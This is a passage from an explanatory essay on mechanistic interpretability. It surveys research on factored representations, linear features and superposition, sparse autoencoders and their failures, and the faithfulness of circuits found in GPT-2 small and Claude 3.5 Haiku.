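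If the processes are independent, ten numbers are enough to recover all 243 probabilities. For example, if the first process is in state A with probability 0.5 and the second is in state B with probability 0.2, the probability of both is 0.1. Ten numbers are also enough when one process influences another, provided the observed numbers contain everything needed to update each process separately.

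A transformer could therefore predict equally well with either kind of representation. A joint representation would need 135 directions to account for 95 percent of the variation in the model's activations, while a factored one would need 10. An untrained model needed about 100, and after training the number settled at 11. The main model was only 120 units wide, too narrow to hold all 242 dimensions of the joint representation, but a model with 480 units gave similar results, so lack of room alone doesn't explain the factoring.

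They also tested whether the five processes occupied separate directions. They varied the symbols of one process, kept the others fixed, and recorded which directions the activations moved in. The dimensions they found for each process added up to 14, while all five together occupied 12. The two figures would have been equal if the directions were completely separate, so they were nearly separate but overlapped slightly. The models still learned to track the processes separately when each one depended on those before it in a chain.

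The researchers also tested data that a factored representation can't handle exactly, by replacing some of the numbers in the sequence with unmarked random ones. Suppose a number, if real, is evidence that the first process is in state A and the second is in state B. Later evidence for A makes the number more likely to be real, and so makes B more likely too. Separate probabilities for each process can't record this link. Even so, at every level of noise, the models first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

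This is good evidence of a bias towards factoring, because the models factored before it was the best solution and when it reduced their accuracy. They were also trained without weight decay, so it can't explain the factoring. Recurrent networks showed a similar pattern when small, but less clearly when larger, so the bias may depend partly on the architecture.

### Whether the two results conflict

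The two experiments are compatible, although Shai and colleagues present theirs as a reason for optimism in reply to Kumar and colleagues. The skull network had to fit the 65,536 pixels of a single, unchanging image and could treat each part separately. The transformer's sequences were eight numbers long, so about 10²¹ were possible, far too many to learn one by one. The same five processes reappeared in constantly changing combinations, much like the shared subproblems in Kashtan and Alon's varying goals.

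The experiments also measure different things. Shai and colleagues measured where a model stores information about each process, so their result is about factoring. It doesn't show unification, which would mean using one mechanism for similar processes. Three of the five processes were of the same type, so a model that reused its parts might update all three with one mechanism. The transformers could have had a separate mechanism for each and still passed every test of their geometry. The skull network's main failure was in unification, because it drew the left and right sides separately when one mechanism could have done both.

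Geometry also can't show that a model uses the five sets of directions independently. The next test would be an interchange intervention that replaces the directions for one process with their values from another sequence. If this changed only the model's predictions for that process, the five processes would be the variables of a very clean abstraction. Its alignment map would be linear, and the researchers would know what each variable meant because they had built the data.

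That last advantage disappears with natural text, where nobody knows in advance what the factors are or whether they are approximately independent. The noise experiment suggests that models will represent the factors as independent at first, then lose some of this separation wherever it reduces accuracy. Large language models train for much longer than these small transformers, so they have more time to exploit dependencies between factors. But they must also represent so many things that a full joint representation would be impossible. They will therefore probably factor their representations to some extent, without dividing them completely into independent parts.

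### Training a network to be more orderly

If the training objective causes the disorder, changing it should help. In November 2026, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested this with a second network that they call a unified factored organiser. Lehman and Stanley, who worked on the skull experiment, are among the authors. The organiser tries to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The main network trains on

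L = L_task + λ · L_reconstruction,

where λ sets how much the organiser's errors count. The main network is thus rewarded for activations that follow a regular pattern. The organiser itself learns only from the activations it already reconstructs well, because otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones instead of pushing the main network to change them.

On the Picbreeder butterfly, ordinary training again gave irregular, asymmetrical units. With an organiser, many more units were symmetrical, although the network drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately and the results varied with the random starting weights. So gradient descent can find more orderly solutions when something rewards them. But this kind of order isn't quite modularity, because one of the two successful networks had many redundant units showing nearly the same pattern. Such units are easy to compress, but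 this redundancy is the opposite of having one mechanism for each concept.

Sheppard and colleagues also trained transformers to divide modulo 97, another task that leads to grokking. With weight decay alone, the median network generalised after 98,000 steps. Adding the best organiser cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the organiser cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight networks with the organiser failed to generalise in the time allowed. Part of the benefit comes from forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck, because an organiser with fixed random weights still cut the time from 98,000 steps to 33,000. The experiment shows that regular activations help with generalisation on this task, but not that the resulting network has separate parts.

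Separate parts should make it easier to change one ability without damaging others. Sheppard and colleagues cite a forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley, *Unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting*, as evidence that Picbreeder networks can keep learning without damaging existing abilities. If the result extends to networks trained by gradient descent, researchers would have a practical way to measure modularity by teaching a network something new and seeing what else changes.

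### Readable units and separate parts

Sheppard and colleagues also mention a much more optimistic essay by Cammarata from October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most single units in large models are understandable and that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled ones. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that InceptionV1's unit for cats and cars detects a V shape they share. If so, the unit is a reusable part that looked like an arbitrary mixture. The same article reports that Chris Potts, a researcher at Stanford, considers the essay little more than a hunch.

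Some evidence suggests that language models reuse parts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models before and after further training and found that new behaviours reuse functions that single units already had. The skull network lacked this kind of reuse. However, the finding concerns single units, not larger mechanisms.

A network can be hard to divide into separate parts even if each of its units is understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open models need to process each word or word fragment if their loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Each prediction in the largest model therefore depends on many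 more units acting together. Unless those units form groups that interact only weakly with each other, an explanation of the model would be very long even if researchers knew what each unit did.

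## Features, superposition and the choice of variables

A causal abstraction needs variables, and single units are the obvious candidates because they are easy to measure and change. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model read the texts that most strongly activated a unit and described what they had in common. It then used only that description to guess which of 20 new texts would activate the unit. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the average for 100 units in an ordinary transformer was 0.565. This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's claim that most units in large models are understandable. But GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the descriptions, is weak by current standards and may have missed some patterns.

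A unit can be polysemantic just because the network's variables lie along other directions, as in the earlier two-unit network whose weights rotated its inputs by 20 degrees. In some parts of a transformer, no nonlinear function acts on the units one by one. We could multiply the activations there by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's weights without changing the network's behavior. We therefore have no reason to expect features in those parts to line up with units.

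The definition of a feature is also unclear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only concepts people understand, which excludes anything a network discovers that people haven't. They prefer the third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit to it. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. Also, nobody can check it for a property that no existing network gives its own unit.

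### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network encodes each feature as a direction in a layer's activations. If f₁ to f_d are the values of d features on some input, and w₁ to w_d are their directions, the layer's activations are approximately

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

A network therefore represents two features at once by adding their vectors, and represents a feature more strongly by making its vector longer. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The hypothesis allows features to be complicated functions of the input. For example, sarcasm depends on how the words in a sentence interact, but the network could still store whether a sentence is sarcastic along one direction.

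Elhage and colleagues offer three reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. First, a unit computes a weighted sum, so a unit that matches a pattern becomes more active as the match improves. Second, the next layer can read a direction in a single step, whereas it would need several layers to decode a more complicated format. Third, if a feature has the same direction in every context, whatever the network learns about it in one context carries over to others. These reasons suggest that linear features are convenient for a network, but they don't show that all its features are linear.

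*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts linearly, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts linearly. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, including the success of linear probes and of steering (adding a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour). The strong version is false for at least some models, such as small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly.

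### How training makes directions parallel

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) works out exactly how linear features form in a simple case. Suppose a network's inputs are squares and circles that are either red or blue. Subtracting its average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction for shape among red objects, and doing the same for blue objects gives another. The cosine of the angle between these directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Yang and colleagues call this cosine "abstraction", but I will call it parallelism, another name for it in neuroscience, to avoid confusion with causal abstraction.

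For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, parallelism at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x is the variation in the inputs that depends on the particular combination of shape and colour, divided by the variation that depends on shape alone. ν_y is the same ratio for the outputs the network must learn. If ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.04, parallelism ends at 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If either ratio is zero, it ends at 1. Training a network to name shape and colour separately makes ν_y zero, but Yang and colleagues point out that the targets are noisier when a model learns to predict the next word.

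Networks that start with very small weights come close to perfect parallelism and can stay there for a long time, even if they would eventually lose some of it. Deeper networks end with more parallelism if the targets have more of it than the inputs. However, the nonlinear functions that Yang and colleagues studied never strengthen parallelism and generally weaken it. To test this in Gemma 4, an open language model, they removed the nonlinear function from the block of units just before the activations they measured. Parallelism rose for all 18 concepts they tested, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. Linear probes also generalised better, but only by about one percentage point on average.

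The theory covers only two yes-or-no concepts, assumes very symmetrical data, and is exact only for networks without nonlinear functions. Still, it derives linear features from gradient descent, which is a better reason to expect them than convenience. It also suggests that linearity is a matter of degree and depends on the data. In one of the paper's examples, an image network trained on coloured shapes levelled off well below perfect parallelism.

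### When a direction counts as a representation

Finding a direction that tracks a concept doesn't show that the network uses that direction. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

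Harding illustrates this with a case in which BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict parts of speech from the activations and checks it on new sentences. To test for use, the researcher removes this information, leaving the other activations' content unchanged, and sees whether BERT's judgements get worse. Harding adds that the removal must work against every plausible way later layers could read the information, since no single probe is certain to read it as they do. The third criterion matters for explaining errors. If BERT did mistake "waltzes" for a verb, changing the representation from verb to noun should correct its judgement.

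*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts criteria similar to the first two but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. Rejecting it may be right for a definition of representation, but safety auditors want to explain failures, so they need variables whose values can be wrong.

OthelloGPT, a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, has variables that seem to meet all three criteria. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Linear probes read the board from these directions with 99 percent accuracy. When the researchers added a direction to the activations to change the state of a square,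 the activations misrepresented the real board, and the model predicted the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors. But the researchers knew the rules of Othello and could list the variables in advance, which nobody can do for a language model.

### Five features in two dimensions

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy model that compresses a list of features, x, into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

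h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, and b holds a constant for each feature. Training minimises the squared error for each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

They trained this model with five features and two dimensions. When all five features were usually active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time, the model stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a regular pentagon.

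The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each direction has length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by about −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, measuring h along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding a constant of −0.31 before applying ReLU removes the two false signals, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. This leaves 0.69 for the first feature, and longer directions could make up for some of the loss.

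When the first and third features are both active, the measurements are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the same correction, the model misses both active features and outputs the second, which is inactive. If each feature is active 10 percent of the time, about four-fifths of the inputs with any active features have exactly one, so such errors are rare enough to tolerate. If features were active most of the time, the model would make these errors often.

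The nonlinear function is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, show this with two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. ReLU recovers both features unless they are active together, and the share of each feature's variance that it explains is

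1 − p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.05, this is about 95 percent. The best linear probe explains only half, no matter how rare the features are. A low linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

### Room for a great many features

In two dimensions, five directions overlap a lot. In thousands of dimensions, far more directions can be nearly perpendicular, because the overlap between two random directions is a sum of many small terms that mostly cancel. In n dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√n, which is 0.01 when n is 10,000.

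Choosing directions at random gives a lower bound on how many nearly orthogonal ones fit in n dimensions. The probability that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below e^(nε²/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than one, and some set of N directions must have no such pairs. With 10,000 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.1, this gives e²⁵, or about 70 billion directions.

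A network can't use all this room, because small overlaps add up when many features are active. If 100 features are active with a value of 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the typical interference on any other feature is about √(100/10,000), or 0.1. The number of features a layer can usefully store also depends on the method used to recover them. According to Shi and colleagues, for a single linear map to recover every combination of k active features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as k². For sparse optimisation, which searches for the few features that together best fit the activations, the width only has to grow in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. The next layer of a network can't run such a search, so researchers may be able to recover features that the network itself can't easily read.

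### Computing with features in superposition

A causal abstraction needs rules as well as variables, so a network must be able to compute new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can compute the absolute values of several features in superposition. They suggest that an ordinary network may be "noisily simulating" a much larger and sparser one, in which every feature has its own unit.

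Networks need more dimensions to compute features than to store them. The number of dimensions needed to store yes-or-no features grows only with the logarithm of their number. For computation, Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024), who studied networks of fixed depth that must be able to compute any set of outputs from a certain family of logical tasks. With m units per layer, such a network can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, which is roughly ten million for 10,000 units, ignoring constants. The limit arises because the network has only about m² weights per layer, and these must specify which inputs each new feature depends on. It is a limit on what a network can compute for the whole family of tasks. Sharkey and colleagues note that there is much less research on how networks compute in superposition than on how they store features.

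If Elhage and colleagues are right, the simulated network is the natural candidate for a causal abstraction, but it may not be clean. It has more variables than the real network has units, so it is "much shorter" only if each rule involves very few variables, or if we count only the variables active on a given input. It is also only approximate, because interference changes the effects of interventions.

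### What a sparse autoencoder looks for

In the toy model, researchers choose the features and can read their directions from W. In a language model they know neither, so they estimate both with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that takes a layer's activations x, computes a long list of numbers z, and tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

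The numbers in z are called latents, and there are often 16 to 64 times as many of them as there are dimensions in x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term, a constant λ times the sum of the latents' values, favours reconstructions that use few latents. Some newer designs instead fix the number of latents that may be active.

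Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on the assumptions that activations are sums of directions, that few features are active at once, and that the sparsest accurate reconstruction uses the same features as the network. The last assumption can fail even when the others hold. Suppose a model represents the word "elephant" with two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words that begin with "e" and one for elephants. If an SAE has a latent for each direction, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the elephant latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can produce the same reconstruction alone, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The "begins with e" latent then stays inactive on "elephant", so anyone who treats it as the network's variable will make wrong predictions about that word. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Sharkey and colleagues list it among the reasons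 to doubt that sparsity is a good guide to interpretability.

### Features in large models

Early results were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that the activity of SAE features was easier to predict from their descriptions than the activity of directions found by other methods, especially in early layers. Other researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal language in small transformers. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on its Claude 3 Sonnet model and found a feature that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Results like this show that some SAE features have causal effects that match their descriptions. But forcing a feature far above its normal range reveals little about what it does in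 ordinary use.

The reconstructions also leave out a lot. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. According to Sharkey and colleagues, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction made GPT-4's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers can partly predict both the direction and the size of the missing part from the original activations, so it isn't just noise. These SAEs systematically miss something that GPT-4 uses, which could be rarer features, features of a different kind, or computation that doesn't divide into features at all.

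Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features when all the assumptions about the data hold. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and almost none of the rarer ones. The fourth design found 43 percent in that setting and 99.9 percent when all features were equally common. An SAE's failure to find features is therefore weak evidence against superposition, and accurate reconstruction is equally weak evidence that it has found the network's variables.

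### Disappointing results in practice

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the original activations generalised to new kinds of request better than probes that used a few SAE latents. The team decided to put less effort into SAE research. The probe results count against SAEs more than against linear features, because the better probe was itself a single direction. The model represented something close to the concept linearly, but the SAE had not isolated it.

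SAEs sometimes do much better. Sharkey and colleagues mention a latent that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the dataset's official labels. However, the latents an SAE learns depend on its training data. SAEs trained on general text tend to lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. If latents were the model's basic variables, they shouldn't depend on which texts researchers chose for training the SAE.

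The scores that researchers use to judge SAEs can also be misleading. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described each latent and tried to recognise the text that activates it. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the scores were about as high for the random copies as for the trained models. They fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

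A likely explanation is that text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve this pattern well enough for an SAE to find a latent for the word. Such a latent is easy to describe, but training did not create it. Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference, which is that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. So SAEs probably do find something that training creates, but the interpretability score doesn't measure it.

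Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem when they randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Some of their SAEs for Gemma 2 had fixed random directions, some had fixed random weights that determine which latents activate, and some had directions that had to stay close to random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

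The SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their starting points could still learn a great deal, so their competitive results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a component of up to 0.6 along a perpendicular direction. Two random directions in this layer would typically overlap by only about 0.02. The SAEs with completely fixed parts are a stronger test, and they were competitive too. A researcher who reports a high score therefore needs to show that a randomised SAE, and a randomised model, would have scored much lower.

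### Curved features

Some features don't fit on a single line. Lee and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle, and years along a curve. Language models also represent numbers on a helix. An SAE could represent the circle with seven latents, one for each day, but their values wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday. "Two days later" is a single rotation if the circle is the variable, but a table of seven rules if each day has its own latent. The choice therefore affects the abstraction's length, even if both options reconstruct the activations equally well.

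The same can happen in a model whose features appear perfectly linear. Lee and colleagues showed that the 192 directions in OthelloGPT have a shared structure. They assigned a vector to each square and to each of the three states, then combined them by multiplication to get a direction for every square and state. The resulting directions still decoded the board with 99 percent accuracy, using 56,582 numbers instead of 98,304. An ordinary compression of the 192 directions to the same size reached only 85 percent. The vectors for squares also reflected the board's layout, since about 60 percent of each square's nearest neighbours in the model were its real neighbours. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model computes with these components, but the 192 directions weren't the shortest description available even though they passed every causal test.

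These findings contradict the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they are consistent with the broader claim that features occupy small linear subspaces, since a circle fits in two dimensions. Many researchers now accept the broader claim, which is more plausible but harder to test because a large enough subspace can contain almost anything. As with non-linear alignment maps, finding a feature in a subspace means little unless the researcher limits the subspace's size in advance.

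### What would count against superposition

Superposition can explain why a network with clean variables looks messy, but people can also use it to defend the belief in clean variables against any evidence. If units are unreadable, a defender can say that the features lie along other directions. If a sparse autoencoder misses part of the activations, the defender can say that it needs more latents, and if the latents are odd, that it needs a better objective. Each reply is reasonable and has sometimes been right, but a defender could give all of them about a network with no clean variables.

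Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could detect them. The comparison is fair, but physicists accepted those particles because they led to predictions that could have failed. The toy model shows that superposition can occur, but its creators say it is very unclear how far this extends to real networks. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or only useful.

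Under the superposition hypothesis, units might become easier to interpret when a network has more room. In *Sparse Transformer*, a much wider dense model scored 0.667 for interpretability, compared with 0.565 for the narrow one. Allowing only a few units to be active at a time raised the score to 0.866 at the same width. A defender of superposition could say that the wider model stored more features in its extra room. If so, the small gain from width isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

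A better test would use a series of SAEs of increasing size on one layer, with a fixed limit on the number of active latents per input. If the hypothesis is right, the model's lost performance should shrink towards zero as the SAEs grow, and should get close to zero well before they have a separate latent for every example. Changing one latent should have roughly the same effect whichever others are active, apart from the interference that their overlaps predict and any interactions that the proposed rules include. The latents should also predict the results of interventions that were not used to find them. Shi and colleagues treat such predictions as the strongest level of evidence about a feature.

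If the lost performance levelled off well above zero across several good methods, and the unexplained part of the activations remained important to the model's behaviour, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The evidence would be stronger if those methods worked on artificial networks of similar size with known features in superposition, because that would rule out the methods as the cause. The gap in GPT-4 is large enough to make this outcome a real possibility, but a gap from one SAE can't show whether larger or better ones would close it.

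## What circuit studies have found

If trained networks usually have clean abstractions, researchers who study one behaviour at a time should keep finding small circuits whose parts have understandable functions. They have found quite a few. How strongly each circuit supports this view depends on how much of the behaviour it explains, on which inputs, and how that was measured.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

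The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads are responsible for most of this behavior. They traced the circuit backwards from the output. At each step they replaced the signal that one head sends to a later component with the signal the same head sends for a sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell.

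At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to (read from) the first "John" and record its position. Previous-token heads and induction heads get the same result less directly. The previous-token heads mark the word "went" as following "John", and the induction heads at the second "John" use this mark to find the first. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads collect the position and identity of the repeated name and pass them to the name-mover heads. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy that name to the output. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers take over if an experimenter disables the regular ones.

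The proposed abstraction is therefore a three-step algorithm: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the remaining name. Tests of individual heads support it. Given a name, a name mover head ranks that name among its top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit in three ways. One was faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. In the full model, "Mary" scores 3.56 higher than "John" on average, on a logarithmic scale. With every other head frozen at its average for three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87 percent of this difference.

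A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after an experimenter disables the same heads in both. A circuit with only one of two redundant mechanisms would be perfectly faithful but incomplete, because disabling that mechanism would break the circuit but not the full model. The indirect-object circuit did well when Wang and colleagues disabled random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the sets that made the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original lead for the correct name, so the circuit must leave out something important.

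A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. Each head changed the lead by at least 1 percent of the lead's original size in at least one setting, so none was irrelevant, though some contributed very little.

The circuit also covers a narrow piece of behaviour. It explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but much less of why the model outputs a name at all. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, but gives it an average probability of only 49 percent, because other words are possible too. By the accuracy measure in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the model gets 79.7 percent of prompts right. The sentences came from only 15 templates, and the account leaves out the feed-forward layers, although the model can't do the task with all of them after the first disabled.

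Still, the circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model drops whichever name appears twice, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence about John instead did not raise the error rate. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in these longer prompts.

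### Faithfulness scores that change with the test

The figure of 87 percent depends on how an experimenter disables the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that go into such a test. For example, an experimenter can disable whole heads or only the connections between them, and replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares used the same combination.

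Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions in the sentence, but tested it by disabling whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues disabled connections instead, the median score rose well above 100 percent, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they disabled parts at every position or used values from other prompts.

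Scores also differed greatly between prompts, which the average doesn't show. On some prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's lead, because the full model hardly preferred either name. If the model's lead is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000 percent. These extreme scores come partly from dividing by a very small lead, but scores on more typical prompts varied widely too. A circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others can look faithful on average without matching the model on any of them.

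Some of the instability would occur even in a network with a perfectly clean algorithm. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. In one of these transformers, a connection carries only the positions of the words. Setting it to zero breaks the network, but replacing it with values from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the test, even though the algorithm is known. Similarly, setting activations in GPT-2 small to zero removes the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with their average over similar sentences keeps it. The two methods test circuits for different tasks, so researchers need to say which task they mean.

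Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three statistical tests to six circuits. The tests check whether the circuit outperforms the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit, whether disabling the circuit removes all the information the model needs for the task, and whether the circuit is free of unnecessary connections. Two circuits are in Tracr transformers. Two others, in small trained transformers, are a circuit for continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and a circuit for naming variables in Python documentation. The last two, in GPT-2 small, are the indirect-object circuit and a circuit for completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

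| Circuit | Performs like the model | Removing it removes the ability | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The performance test is harsh, because a circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails it completely. The other failures are harder to excuse. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either less faithful. Still, the circuits aren't arbitrary, since both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. They include important parts of the mechanism in GPT-2 small, but either their boundaries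 are wrong or the mechanism has no sharp boundary.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Another difficulty is that disabling part of a network can change what the other parts do. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular name movers, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. The team suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

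Dropout can't be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they disabled one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of disabling single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair, usually incomplete, in models of many sizes and from several families.

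Self-repair can happen without any mechanism for detecting damage. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the indirect-object circuit to the two negative name movers. Unlike the backup heads, these heads work by lowering the score of a name that earlier heads have already made likely. When an experimenter disables the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so "Mary" loses less of its lead.

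The effect of disabling a part can therefore greatly understate what the part normally does. A causal abstraction is still possible, since it can include a rule for what the backup heads do when the name movers are missing. But every such rule makes the abstraction longer, and leaving the rules out makes it wrong about some interventions. McGrath and colleagues also report that disabling a layer usually affects only a few of the later layers, which is more encouraging for people who want to study one part at a time.

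### Tracing features in a production model

A whole attention head is a large component that can do many unrelated things. In 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses features as the parts instead, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. They train an auxiliary network, the cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a very large set of features, few of which are active at once. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations that enter each layer, the features at layer l and the imitation of that layer's output are

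a_l = JumpReLU(W_l x_l)

ŷ_l = V₁→l a₁ + V₂→l a₂ + … + V_l→l a_l.

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The matrices V let a feature contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer.

Putting the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next word for 50 percent of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right, but with less than 80 percent confidence.)

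To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding error terms equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong and freezing how much each attention head draws from each position. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms make up the difference, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. The corrections make the input to each feature a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. The attribution graph of these contributions can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the weaker ones and group similar features by hand.

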